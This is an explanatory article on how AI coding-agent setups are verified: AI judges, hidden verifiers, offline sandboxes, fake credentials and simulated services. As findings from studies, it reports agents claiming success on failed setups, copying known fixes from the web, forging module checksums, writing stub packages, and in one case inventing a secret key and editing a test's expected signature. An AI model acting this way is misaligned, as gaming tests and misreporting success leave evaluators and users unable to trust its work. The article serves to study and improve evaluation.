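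The tools' own signals gave success rates 23 to 52 points higher than this verdict. The gap was widest for EnvBench's agent. Pyright found no missing imports for 90% of repositories, but Zhou and colleagues report that only 38% passed when the prosecutor checked that the dependencies imported inside the container. The 38% probably reflects more than imports. It is also the overall pass rate of the weakest tool, which trailed SetupX's 92% by 54 points, and the overall rate depends on tests and documented commands as well.

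The judge protects against false failures better than against false passes, because it can dismiss a charge but doesn't look for new ones. If the prosecutor overlooks a fault, the setup passes. Both roles also used the same language model as the setup agents, so the model may fail to notice its own setup mistakes when checking. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* gives evidence of false passes by SetupX, which mostly reported success even when its agent had written a stub for a package it could not obtain.

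The ranking of the eight systems calls for more caution than the gap. SetupX came first with 92%, followed by Claude Code (running on Qwen, not Anthropic's own model) with 73%. But SetupX draws on a store of past fixes, and the instructions for building it describe the prosecutor's charges as the best source of lessons. The researchers removed every entry that came from the 100 test repositories, so SetupX had not seen the answers, but unlike its rivals, it had learned from the standards of the judge that ranked it. Without the store, SetupX passed 82%.

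The gap does not depend on which tool came first, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a comparable drop using fixed checks instead of AI judges. A prosecutor that brought false charges could have widened the gap, but probably not to 52 points unless the judge upheld many of them.

For projects that need several repositories or services, Zhou and colleagues relied on three human evaluators instead. One of these projects was the Python client for the TerminusDB database. Both SetupX and another agent, Qwen Code, started a database server and installed the client. Qwen Code then collected 1,499 tests and stopped without running them. SetupX ran the integration tests in one file, of which 122 passed and five were skipped. The evaluators rated SetupX higher. The same tests might also have passed in Qwen Code's environment, but collecting them didn't show whether they would.

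### Running an experiment from the paper

The strongest check in the table is to run the program's real job. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents this way on 51 tasks, each using the code released with a scientific paper. AI accounts for 25 tasks, computer systems for 19 and other sciences for seven. The agent receives the paper, the code and a fresh virtual machine, and has 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task, to make the code run. It may not use Docker, because it is meant to solve the installation problems itself and because five tasks involve building a Linux kernel, which a container cannot replace.

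A hidden verifier then runs a shortened experiment from the paper. It first searches the log for general failures such as crashes and missing packages. If it finds none, it checks for the outputs that the experiment should produce. Of the 181 failed runs, 99 (54.7%) passed the first check but failed the second.

The agents also had to run a simple test of their own and write a report. The table shows how often they stopped voluntarily in the failed runs, and how often they then reported success.

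| Model | Pass rate | Failed runs | Agent chose to stop | Stopped and reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 25 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 37 | 15 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 45 | 28 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 47 | 42 | 17 |

Wang, Qian and colleagues call misjudged completion the dominant problem because agents chose to stop in 102 of the 181 failures. However, the two weakest models account for 70 of those 102, and in 32 cases the agent admitted that the setup was only partial. The 60 cases in which the agent reported success are more worrying. The three strongest models reported success every time they stopped voluntarily and failed.

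In 86 of the 102 cases, the agent had run something substantial, such as a program from the repository or a training command, but it had tested a different part of the code from the verifier, or a less demanding one. In the other 16, the agent had only imported a package, printed a help message, run a toy example or written the report.

Current models would probably score higher, and more capable agents may also choose better tests. But the results for the three strongest models suggest that an outside check is still needed, even when an agent confidently reports that the environment works.

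### The AdaLoRA verifier

One DeployBench task uses the code for AdaLoRA, a 2023 method for fine-tuning a language model by training a small number of added weights. AdaLoRA stores these weights in a factored form based on the singular value decomposition, and it assigns more of them to the parts of the model where they matter most.

GPT-5.3-Codex installed the machine-learning framework PyTorch and the repository's own package, `loralib`. It then wrote a test using a toy model with one AdaLoRA layer. The test passed, and the agent reported success and stopped.

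The hidden verifier instead ran `run_glue.py`, the repository's script for the paper's experiment. This script fine-tunes a language model called DeBERTa to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The run stopped because the package `huggingface_hub` was missing. The toy model had not needed that package because it loaded no real model or data.

To pass, an environment has to meet several conditions, and each excludes a different kind of false pass:

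- The verifier runs the paper's own script, so a working toy model is not enough.
- The run must use the GPU, which excludes a version of PyTorch that works only on the main processor.
- The output files must be new and contain data. Files left over from an earlier run do not count.
- One of them must be `rank_pattern.json`, which the program writes when it redistributes the added weights. A run with that part switched off would not produce it.

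The full experiment would take too long, so the verifier uses 64 training examples and three training steps, and finishes within minutes. It still loads the real model and data and uses both parts of the method. Nobody had to list `huggingface_hub` among the things to check, because the script could not run without it. Running the intended job narrows the fidelity gap mainly because the job fails if any package, file or driver it needs is missing, including those that the verifier's author never thought of.

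A run this short cannot show that the environment would reproduce the paper's accuracy or that the full training data would fit in memory. It also doesn't test the repository's other scripts.

DeployBench also doesn't check whether the setup would work on a second machine, because its verifier runs on the one the agent prepared. *BenchMeUp* (2026), which presents a system for building benchmarks, tests this by replaying an agent's scripts in a fresh container. In 108 of 198 cases, a stage that had worked in the agent's container failed in the new one, usually because it relied on something the agent had installed or left behind.

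### What a good verifier costs

Static analysis is easy to scale because the same command works for every Python project. Eliseeva and colleagues could therefore cover 994 repositories, while DeployBench has 51 tasks. For each task, the DeployBench researchers got the artefact working themselves, chose a short experiment that still used the main parts of the code, wrote the verifier by hand, and wrote a setup script that reproduced the working environment. The script then had to pass the verifier on a fresh machine. Every evaluation also needs a virtual machine, and 22 of the tasks need a GPU.

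Language models could write the verifiers, but they are not yet good at it. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks, then tried each verifier on valid and invalid solutions. The models' verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Verifiers from the best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones. The tasks involved calling tools, changing records and fixing code, so the rates for environment setup may differ.

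Most of the false failures came from verifiers that rejected every solution to a task. For eight of the 16 faulty verifiers the researchers examined closely, the agent had submitted its work without ever seeing a correct solution pass. For others, the agent had tried only one kind of correct solution. Two verifiers for the plotting library Matplotlib rejected any change in a folder where a legitimate fix could go.

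### When the verifier is wrong

People make mistakes in verifiers as well. Yin and colleagues first audited the existing verifiers for 267 tasks and excluded 45 tasks because of defects, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. In 35 of them, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. This is a serious fault in checking an environment, because pytest may skip exactly those tests whose packages are missing. In another task, the verifier looked for an alert on a web page, and if the browser failed to start, it counted that as proof that there was no alert.

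Checks can also fail when the code is correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a harness error found after the experiment. The harness called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including the reference solution. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 tests counted as invalid.

A reference solution helps to expose this kind of error, and DeployBench has one for every task. But a passing reference solution shows only that the verifier accepts one working environment. The verifier could still reject another that puts its files elsewhere, so DeployBench specifies the folder layout in its instructions and checks alternative locations for outputs.

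A more thorough test would run the verifier on several working environments and several broken ones. For AdaLoRA, a tester could install the packages with a different package manager and confirm that the verifier still passes, then remove `huggingface_hub` and confirm that it fails. Yin and colleagues also altered the verifiers, such as by deleting one condition at a time, and required the verdict to change on at least one test case. If someone deleted the condition about `rank_pattern.json` and every verdict stayed the same, the test cases would need to include a run in which AdaLoRA never redistributes its weights.

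## What changes when the sandbox has no network access?

Many evaluators disconnect the sandbox from the internet while the agent works, while the verifier runs, or both. This makes results easier to repeat, because packages and websites change between runs. It also saves money when thousands of agents would otherwise download the same packages or call paid services. Evaluators also disconnect the sandbox for safety. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes training a model for coding and other work, warns that agents can harm external systems through their behaviour or the number of their requests. In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing with internet access acted against a real software project.

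Coding benchmarks have a further reason to cut the connection: their answers are often online.

### Answers that agents can look up

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro take their tasks from changes that open-source projects have already made, so an agent with internet access can download the solution. In 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how often this happens. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that an AI auditor read the records of 731 SWE-Bench Pro attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged whether the agent had retrieved a known fix, without knowing which attempts had passed. The auditor found that the agent had done so in 63% of the successful attempts. Across all attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the repository's version history in 9%.

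Cursor then removed the version history and blocked every network destination except package registries. Scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. The older Opus 4.6's score dropped by less than one percentage point.

The audit's 63% amounts to about 400 of the roughly 637 tasks Opus 4.8 passed, but in the rerun its score fell by the equivalent of only about 100 tasks. It could apparently have solved most of the 400 without looking anything up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, reports a similar pattern. One model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked GitHub.

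The fall in the score is also an imperfect measure of cheating, because blocking the web removes documentation that a developer would normally read. Some of the lost passes may have been legitimate.

### An image newer than the bug

In one of Cursor's cases, the task came from a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a command-line tool for processing JSON data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy worked correctly because the container image was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the solution instead of working one out.

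Cutting the network would have stopped the search, but the container would still have had a mismatch between the old source code that the agent had to repair and an installed jq program that was newer and already worked. A less suspicious agent might have concluded that there was no bug. A test that called the installed program instead of the one built from the source code would have passed even if the agent had repaired nothing.

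Evaluators can avoid this by installing the package versions that were available on the date of the bug report, much as Fujii and colleagues did with their dated package index. They can also confirm that the bug appears in the image before any agent starts.

An image can also be too old. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of theirs before two common agent programs would install. Older Alpine Linux images lacked a recent C++ library, and the Debian 11 images relied on package sources that were no longer supported.

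### What an offline test leaves out

A program can pass every offline test without opening a connection to another machine. The table lists failures those tests can miss and a way to expose each one.

| Part of the network | A failure in production | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Name resolution | The program uses a server name that production's name server does not know | Look up the name from the production network |
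| Proxy | The program ignores the proxy settings, and the firewall blocks its direct connection | Run it on a test network whose only exit is a proxy |
| Certificates | A company's own authority signed the server's certificate, and the image does not trust that authority | Connect to a local server with a certificate from a private authority |
| Timeouts and retries | The server answers too late, and the program gives up or repeats the request | Use a local server that waits before replying |
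| Rate limits | The service refuses the 101st request in a minute | Use a local server that refuses requests above a limit |
| Downloads at start-up | The program needs a large file that the sandbox had already stored | Start it with an empty cache |
| Changed interfaces | The service has renamed a field since the test was written | Call the live service |

Several of these tests need only a deliberately faulty local server, so they can run in an offline sandbox. Name resolution and changed interfaces are harder to test because they depend on information outside the sandbox.

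### One order sent to three servers

Suppose an agent writes a Python program that places an order with an online shop:

```python
reply = requests.post("http://shop.example/orders", json=order, timeout=2)
reply.raise_for_status()
print("Order placed")
```

The second line stops the program if the server reports an error. The test uses record and replay. A developer sent the real shop one request, a tool saved it and the reply, and every later test receives the saved reply.

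With the recording, the tool intercepts the call before it reaches the network. It finds a saved request with the same method and address and returns the saved reply, status 201, which means the shop created the order. The program prints "Order placed" and the test passes without looking up a domain name, opening a connection or waiting for a reply.

Now suppose the live server is slow. The program finds the server, connects and sends the order, which the server saves but takes five seconds to acknowledge. After two seconds without a reply, the `requests` library raises a timeout error and the program crashes, although the order exists. If the agent tries to fix this by sending the order again, the customer may end up with two orders. A safe retry needs an identifier that lets the shop recognise the repeated order.

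Finally, suppose the shop has moved to an encrypted address. The server answers with status 301, a redirect to `https://shop.example/orders`. When the library follows the redirect, it changes the POST request into a GET request, as browsers commonly do, and drops the order data. The server handles the GET request by returning a list of existing orders with status 200. The program finds no error and prints "Order placed", even though the shop has not recorded an order.

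A fresh recording would include the redirect, but a test that checks only for the printed message would still pass. To catch both faults, the test needs a local server that can delay or redirect a request, and it must count the orders at the end.

### Correct code that fails offline

Isolation can also make correct code fail its tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, its evaluation blocks network access to prevent cheating and leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its systems. Typically, the tests need the network or the project does not work with its specified package versions. Earlier runs on the benchmark's own leaderboard solved 11 of these 16 tasks at least once each, so most can be solved in a suitable environment.

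Leaving out the tasks that need network access hardly changes the average score. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard score would fall from 59.9% to 59.8%. But if an evaluator kept such a task and graded it offline, correct code would fail.

Running the reference solutions is an easy way to find tasks like these, since the fix a project's maintainers accepted should pass. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) reports ten such runs of SWE-bench Verified in a clean environment outside its corporate network. Of the 500 reference solutions, 491 passed every time, two passed nine times out of ten, and seven never passed. An average of 492.8 passed per run, or 98.56%, so an agent that submitted the accepted fix for every task would still have scored below 100%.

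The results had been worse inside the corporate network, where only 454 reference solutions passed at first. After the team downloaded the official images again, 481 passed, and the team suspects that its original images were at fault. The remaining 19 failures came from three known problems with the astronomy library Astropy, tests that pass and fail at random, and the company's proxy.

All internet traffic had to pass through the proxy server. The team set environment variables inside each container to direct programs to it, but these variables broke several repositories. This can happen when a test starts a small web server and then calls it. Unless the settings exempt local addresses, the call goes to the proxy, which cannot reach a server inside the container. The Centre for Software Excellence recommends running the proxy on the host machine instead, so the containers need no special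 variables.

That is a good remedy if production has no such proxy. But if the production servers use the same variables, some of those failures may also happen there.

Reruns can reveal much larger problems than these. On FeatBench, a benchmark of 156 tasks in which agents add features to existing software, the reference solutions passed 37.3% of the time on average. Repairing the environment raised this to 83.3%, and GPT-5's score rose from 21.8% to 41.0%. After the team moved to a different harness, fixed more dependency, memory and test-running problems, and removed one task, the reference solutions passed 99.8% of the time. Although the network was not the main cause, anyone comparing online and offline scores should first check that the reference solutions pass in both settings.

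### Changing only the dependencies

Even if the reference solution passes offline, another correct solution might not, because it may need a different package. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested this on the original SWE-Bench Pro. They took patches, meaning sets of code changes, that the official grader had accepted with network access. They then ran each patch three times in each of the following setups, none of which had a real internet connection:

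1. To imitate network access, a local mirror supplied every Go module that the patch's tests requested. A module is a package in the programming language Go.
2. In the offline setup, the tests could use only what the image already contained.
3. In the restored setup, the researchers added the modules that the patch had requested from the mirror, but left out other versions of the project under repair, since a later one might contain the fix.

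Of the 281 patches with usable results, the setups differed only for the 59 written in Go, because the mirror added nothing for Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. All 59 Go patches passed offline.

This result is reassuring but does not rule out a small risk. If each patch independently had a probability *p* of failing offline, the chance of seeing no failures among 59 would be (1 − *p*)^59. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is 4.95%, so the data cannot exclude a failure rate of 3%, the rate the researchers had set out to test. Excluding it by the same 5% standard would take 99 independent patches without a failure. The 59 patches also come from only 25 tasks, so they are probably not fully independent.

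A second comparison did find false failures. The researchers chose 11 Go tasks whose reference solutions change the version of a module, and built an offline cache of the modules those solutions needed. With this cache, all 11 reference solutions passed, but 6 of 15 accepted patches failed. All six passed once the researchers added the modules those patches used. On one task, patches from three models failed because each needed a version of the `semver` library that the reference solution did not use.

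The same paper reruns 1,929 evaluations without network access, which the original runs had. The evaluations come from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and keeps versions that score well.

| Comparison | Verdicts compared | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Image contents alone, against imitated network access | 59 | 0 |
| Cache built for the reference solution, against imitated network access | 15 | 6 |
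| Offline reruns, against the archived verdicts | 1,929 | 23 |
| Rebuilt images, against the older images | 1,929 | 16 |

Only nine of the 23 changes in the archive came from the missing network. They affected two tasks from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, because the tests for those tasks fetch an external web page. Seven more came from a revised list of required tests. The last seven, on a single Django task, have no known cause and did not recur on a second machine. The changes did not affect which agent version came first or how three variants of the system ranked, but the top version led by 13 tasks, and a smaller lead could have been reversed.

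Ding, Tong and colleagues deliberately selected tasks where such failures were likely, so the 6 out of 15 is not an estimate of how common the failures are. They tried to extend the first comparison to 63 more Go tasks, but the result was inconclusive because a reference solution crashed in one of its own control runs. They did not test languages whose packages install during grading, or whether small changes in verdicts would steer a self-improving agent differently over many rounds.

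### Bundles, recordings, allow-lists and live checks

Bundling dependencies in the image makes grading repeatable and suits tasks where every reasonable solution uses the same packages. If solutions may add their own packages, the `semver` case suggests installing whatever each submission declares after the agent has finished, which recovered all six rejected patches. The experiment did not establish whether this also lets incorrect patches through, so evaluators would still need to check.

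Recorded traffic has a similar weakness, because a correct program may send a request that nobody recorded. The recording also goes out of date. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents, gives a rough idea of how much a frozen copy of the web can change a score. On 150 research questions, one model scored 14.0% with a search index built from a saved snapshot of the web and 24.7% with live search. Another scored 17.6% and 32.0%. The snapshot preserved the models' ranking, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence that it would do so generally. The questions also did not involve writing software.

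An allow-list lets the sandbox contact approved addresses and blocks the rest. Cursor's list contained only package registries, which let agents install the packages they need. But a registry may also distribute later releases of the project, which contain the fix. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), an account of DeepSeek's sandbox system, reports that agents retrieved code from GitHub through module proxies, which are servers that distribute Go packages. Redirecting registry requests to a copy saved before the fix was released keeps agents from downloading the fix this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a system that can redirect requests to such copies.

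Filtering network traffic can itself make a sandbox behave differently from production. Reflection AI's system decrypts encrypted traffic to inspect it, then presents the program with a certificate from the sandbox's own certificate authority. Some programs accept only one particular certificate, as a defence against interception, so they fail in this sandbox even though they would work in production.

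While the agent works, Dan and colleagues use a stricter list that permits only the server running the AI model. This stopped the lookups, but some agents then forged the packages they could not download. On three tasks, for example, Gemini either invented checksum entries for Go modules or edited the stored modules directly. These forgeries passed in the agent's sandbox but failed when the researchers applied the patch in a clean container. An imitation library included in the patch can pass there too, so the researchers also search the patches for such libraries.

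The network is turned back on for the verifier because 32 tasks download dependencies during testing. By then the agent has stopped and can't look anything up, but its submitted code runs with a connection and could in principle download an answer. An allow-list is therefore useful at this stage too.

The most informative way to test software that depends on an outside service is probably to grade it offline first, then make a few live calls and record those results separately. The offline grade stays repeatable, and the live calls can reveal a redirect, an untrusted certificate or a renamed field. Running a program that is known to work at the same time helps to interpret a failure. If both fail, the service may be down, but if only the agent's program fails, its code is the more likely cause.

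If the answers were never public, none of this is needed to keep them secret. Jain therefore prefers tasks from private repositories, which let agents search the web as they would in real work. But outsiders cannot easily check these tasks for faults like those in FeatBench.

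## What do fake credentials and simulated services hide?

A live call to an outside service usually needs a credential, such as a password, key or token that identifies the caller. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives good reasons to keep real credentials out of a sandbox: rate limits, the risk of changing real customers' data and the frequent lack of a separate test environment. In its benchmark, a language model writes the replies for all 281 tools. Other sandboxes pair a dummy key with an imitation service that accepts it. Fake keys and imitation services can both lead evaluators to misjudge the code.

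### The life of a credential

Suppose an agent writes a program that books meeting rooms through an online service. The sandbox sets `BOOKING_TOKEN` to `dummy`, and the simulated service never checks it. In production, the service checks the token on every request, and the program must handle each step in the table.

| Step | What happens in production | A fault that the dummy key hides |
|---|---|---|
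| Issue | An administrator registers the program, and the service issues a token | The program expects someone to log in through a browser, and the server has none |
| Storage | The server keeps the token in a protected file | The program looks only in `BOOKING_TOKEN` |
| Scope | The token covers one team's bookings | The program asks for the whole company's bookings |
| Expiry | The token stops working after an hour | The program never requests a new one |
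| Rotation | The company replaces the secret used to request tokens every three months | The program read the secret when it started and keeps using the old one |
| Refusal | The service answers 401 if the token is invalid and 403 if it lacks permission | The program treats both as temporary and repeats the request forever |

Faults in how a credential is issued, stored or scoped tend to appear as soon as the program runs in production. Weber and colleagues' password hash, which lost its dollar signs on the way into the container, was a storage fault. Other faults take longer to appear. A program that never renews its token works for an hour before it fails, and one that never rereads its secret may work for months.

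An imitation service can catch several of these faults if it checks tokens. For example, it could issue tokens that last two seconds, or cancel one halfway through a test. A real token alone wouldn't expose the expiry fault, since most tests finish within an hour. But only the real service can show which permission each call needs.

A dummy key can also make correct code fail. Some tokens encode their own expiry time, and a program that reads this time to renew the token early may crash if it finds the word `dummy` in place of a real token.

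### Permissions that are too wide

A sandbox may contain a working key with administrator rights instead of a fake one, because that is the quickest way to get rid of permission errors. Suppose a booking program looks for a free room by listing every booking in the company. With an administrator's key, it can retrieve all of them, so it passes its tests.

The production token gives access to only one team's bookings. If the service refuses the request with status 403, the program stops and somebody notices. But some services return status 200 with only the bookings the token can access. The program then finds no booking at 10:00 and offers a room that another team has already taken.

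File permissions can cause the same problem. An agent that runs as root, the Linux account with unrestricted rights, can write a program that saves its log in a folder the production account can't write to.

Giving the production program administrator rights would stop the errors, but a bug or a leaked token could then affect every booking in the company. Testing with exactly the permissions that production will grant is safer. The tester can also remove one permission at a time and check that the program reports each refusal clearly.

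### Invented packages and an invented key

When a sandbox lacks a credential altogether, an agent that needs one may make up a substitute. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report by Robin Matter at Uppsala University, tests this with four small repositories. Each needs a package that the agent cannot legitimately obtain:

- `flowlog` needs a package from a private server, and the agent has no login.
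- `sentinelclaim` needs one from a company server that is reachable only from inside the company's network.
- `feedpin` needs a software kit that the vendor distributes through its own channel, for example after registration.
- `certpin` needs a package from a server whose certificate the sandbox does not trust.

No legitimate setup can pass the tests, so a pass means the agent wrote a stub or changed the tests. In almost every run of the first trials, which used models from four companies, agents running in the setup tools Repo2Run and SetupX tried a normal installation and wrote stubs when it failed. Both tools mostly recorded success. Repo2Run only checks that pytest can collect the tests, and a stub with the right function names is enough for that.

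In a modified copy of nonebot2, a chatbot framework, the tests checked the signature on a webhook, a message that one service automatically sends to another. The secret key needed for the check was missing. SetupX's agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and wrote a package that returned it. It also changed the expected signature in the test to match. With that package installed, a real deployment would reject genuine messages because their senders sign with the real key.

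In three other real projects, SetupX found the missing component in a public source instead of fabricating it.

### A rule and a way to report the problem

Telling the agent not to write a replacement package helped only partly. SetupX with the model Qwen3.5-Plus fabricated the package in all 16 runs without this rule and in 15 of 24 runs with the rule in its prompt. That improvement is uncertain, because in a further experiment, where the agent also saw the project's contributor guide at the start, it fabricated the package in all 12 runs with the rule. Some agents restated the rule and then described the replacement package as part of the setup.

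The Uppsala report's next experiments use a purpose-built harness, MinimalSetupAgent, and more realistic versions of `sentinelclaim` and `certpin`. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a rule nor a reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A direct rule to stop and explain, without writing a replacement | 3 | 0 |
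| The direct rule, and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The direct rule seems to account for most of the drop in fabrication. However, with the rule alone, the 13 Qwen runs that did not fabricate continued until they reached the 60-step limit. When the agent also had the reporting tool, which gave it a way to finish, 15 of 16 runs ended with a report of the problem.

These samples are small. Even if all 16 runs were independent, zero fabrications would be compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. They also cover only two repositories. The difference between 15 of 24 and none of 16 does not measure the effect of the reporting tool, because the harness, the prompt and the repositories also changed.

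The remedy did not work in the other harnesses without further changes. In SetupX, 7 of 16 runs still fabricated when reporting was added as another text command, but none did once every action, including reporting, was a structured function the model could call. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still fabricated after the same change. Fabrication stopped only after Matter also replaced the prompt and removed a reminder to pass the tests that was repeated after every step.

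The agents set up the one solvable repository in these experiments in every graded run without reporting a problem, so giving them a way out did not lead them to abandon a task they could finish. A study by Francesca Gomez, summarised in the Uppsala report, offers some broader support. Across eight models, a written policy combined with a reporting tool cut cheating on coding tasks from 23.6% to 5.3%, with no detectable loss in completed tasks.

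The harness must also accept a justified report as a valid result. If it fails every report and passes every stub, an agent scores higher by making something up than by reporting the problem. An evaluator with legitimate access to the missing package can install it before grading, provided the verifier also checks that the program loads that copy and not the agent's stub.

### One booking, four services

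The simplest simulated service returns fixed replies that a developer wrote or recorded in advance. A coded simulator is a program with its own database, so earlier calls affect later ones. A language model can also improvise each reply from a description of the service and the calls so far.

Suppose the booking program creates a booking, moves it, and then reads the room's schedule. The table shows one plausible mistake for each kind of imitation.

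| Call | Real service | Fixed replies | Coded simulator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a booking for Room A at 10:00 | Booking 7, Room A, 10:00 | Booking 7, Room A, 10:00 | Booking 7, Room A, 10:00 | Booking 7, Room A, 10:00 |
| Move booking 7 to 11:00 | Booking 7, 11:00 | Booking 7, 11:00 | Booking 7, Room A, 11:00 | Booking 7, 11:00 |
| Read Room A's schedule | 11:00 taken | 10:00 taken | 11:00 taken | 10:00 and 11:00 taken |

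The fixed replies include a schedule saved before the move, so a correct program appears to have failed. If the developer edited the saved schedule to show 11:00, the correct program would pass, but so would one that never sent the update.

The coded simulator stores the move, but its reply to the update includes the room, and the real service's reply doesn't. A program that prints `reply["room"]` after the update works in the sandbox and crashes in production.

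The language model replies correctly to the update but misses the side effect that moving a booking frees the old slot. A program that looks for a free room at 10:00 would wrongly skip Room A.

Fixed replies also fail on cases that nobody anticipated. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from Sock Shop, a demonstration online shop whose payment service declines charges above $100. A simulation that replayed recorded traffic approved a charge of $100.01 because the recordings contained no declined payment. In the same study, replay reproduced the right values in almost none of 110 test scenarios, but this exaggerates the weakness because most of the recordings omitted the contents of replies and many scenarios deliberately tested errors and edge cases.

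### Checking a coded simulator against the real service

A coded simulator's accuracy is limited by what its author knows about the service. For *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built copies of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, each with a database. They used 328 automated tests to compare the copies with 169 pairs of requests and replies saved from real accounts.

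The comparison exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug. The most frequent was the one in the booking example, where the copy returned a complete record after a change and the real service returned only part of it. In other cases, the copy returned an empty value for a field the real service leaves out, or a fixed value where the real service calculates one. The researchers fixed all 11 kinds before they evaluated any agents. They also recorded 65 surprising behaviours of the real services, which suggests that a simulator written from documentation alone might miss a lot.

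The copies' automated tests mainly compare the structure of replies, so a field with the right name and type but the wrong value could pass. The copies are also incomplete. The Slack copy offers 45 of 83 methods, and a correct program that calls one of the others will fail in the sandbox.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, automated much of this work. They used dedicated test accounts to send valid and deliberately invalid calls to real applications, and a language model then used the recorded behaviour to write a simulator in Python. They tested the simulator on 50 real interaction traces from Lark, a workplace application for chat and calendars. The real service had accepted 25 of the calls and rejected the other 25. Before replaying each call, they recreated the real service's state at the time, so that a missing user or calendar could not cause a false mismatch.

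| Simulator | Valid calls accepted | Invalid calls rejected | Agreement with Lark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from recorded behaviour | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |
| Built from documentation alone | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |

The documentation-only simulator rejected 13 valid calls, often because of restrictions that Lark does not have, so a correct program would have failed on them. This is good evidence for observing the real service before simulating it.

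The 94% reflects only a language model's judgment of whether each call succeeded, not whether the simulator saved the right data afterwards. The test also rebuilt the state before every call, so errors couldn't accumulate as they can in normal use. If a simulator had an independent 92% chance of handling each valid call correctly, it would handle ten in a row correctly only 43% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because errors may cluster in a few tools. Replaying whole sequences without resetting the state would measure it.

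### Language models that improvise

Improvised replies are attractive because nobody has to program the service. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested their accuracy on 400 calls from 167 small simulated environments. For each call, a model received the full current state, the request and the code that handles it, and had to predict the reply and every change to the state. The benchmark compared these predictions with the result of running the code.

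All seven models were almost perfect on calls that changed nothing, but on the 300 calls that changed something, they got the resulting state right only 10–23% of the time. Turning on reasoning mode raised that range only to 19–25%.

Accuracy fell steeply as the number of changes increased. In a larger set with 100 calls at each level, models got the state right for 53% to 81% of calls that made one change, 22% to 39% of those that made two, and 1% to 6% of those that made five. The decline wasn't perfectly steady, because some large updates are easy. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, for example, repeats the same change ten times.

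One of the calls, `verify_otp`, checks a one-time passcode and should update five fields. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right reply, but none got the state right. Three of those six did not change the field that marks the code as verified. A program would receive a reply that the login had worked, but the record would not show the verification.

The scoring is strict, however. One model identified all five fields in that example and failed only because its timestamp, which no model can predict exactly, was 34 seconds off. Among failures on calls with three or more changes, 23% to 28% involved values that exist only at run time, such as clock times and generated identifiers, so most of these failures had other causes. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

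Models also invented rules. Given three valid wildlife observations to store, four models rejected all three. One wrongly reported duplicates, and the other three wrongly reported invalid latitudes. An agent that received such an error might try to fix code that was already correct.

In Zhang's *MIRAGE*, a language model that could read a real service's source code simulated the service and reproduced the values a calling program would see in 93% of scenarios. Zhang also ran eight complete tests of a calling program against both the real service and the simulation, and each test had the same outcome with both.

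The different scoring probably explains much of the gap. Zhang compared only the replies and allowed generated values such as timestamps to differ, while Liu, Hui and colleagues compared the whole stored state. Zhang's scenarios also averaged only 1.7 calls, so a wrong stored value had little chance to show up later. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because the model also handled all 18 scenarios about objects that change over several calls.

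Developers don't have the source code for most outside services. Without it, Zhang's figure drops to 18%, and stronger models fixed few of the failures. Supplying one example reply for each type of request helped more, raising the figure to 40%. Four scenarios concerned the life of a login token. The model got none of them right without source code, and even with it, one of the remaining errors was a wrong token lifetime. A program tested against a reply with that error could renew its token too late.

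A language model can also accept requests it should reject. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, combined fixed rules with a language model to check requests before simulating the reply. Their system caught every error of form, such as text where a number belongs, but only 63% to 71% of errors of meaning, such as a company's name in place of its stock symbol. The real service might refuse the requests whose errors the system missed.

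### Why similar wording is not enough

Developers of simulators often check whether the replies look right. In *SynthTools* (2025), for example, people inspected simulated tools' replies by hand, and a language model judged replies in bulk. These checks catch nonsense, but a plausible reply can still be wrong. Both `{"authorised": true}` and `{"authorised": false}` look plausible, but the second means that the customer has not paid.

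Measures of text similarity have the same limitation. On METEOR, which rates the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, the better Lark simulator scored 0.87 and the documentation-only version scored 0.32. The higher score is encouraging because programs often depend on exact error codes and field names. However, it does not measure whether the one word that matters has the right meaning.

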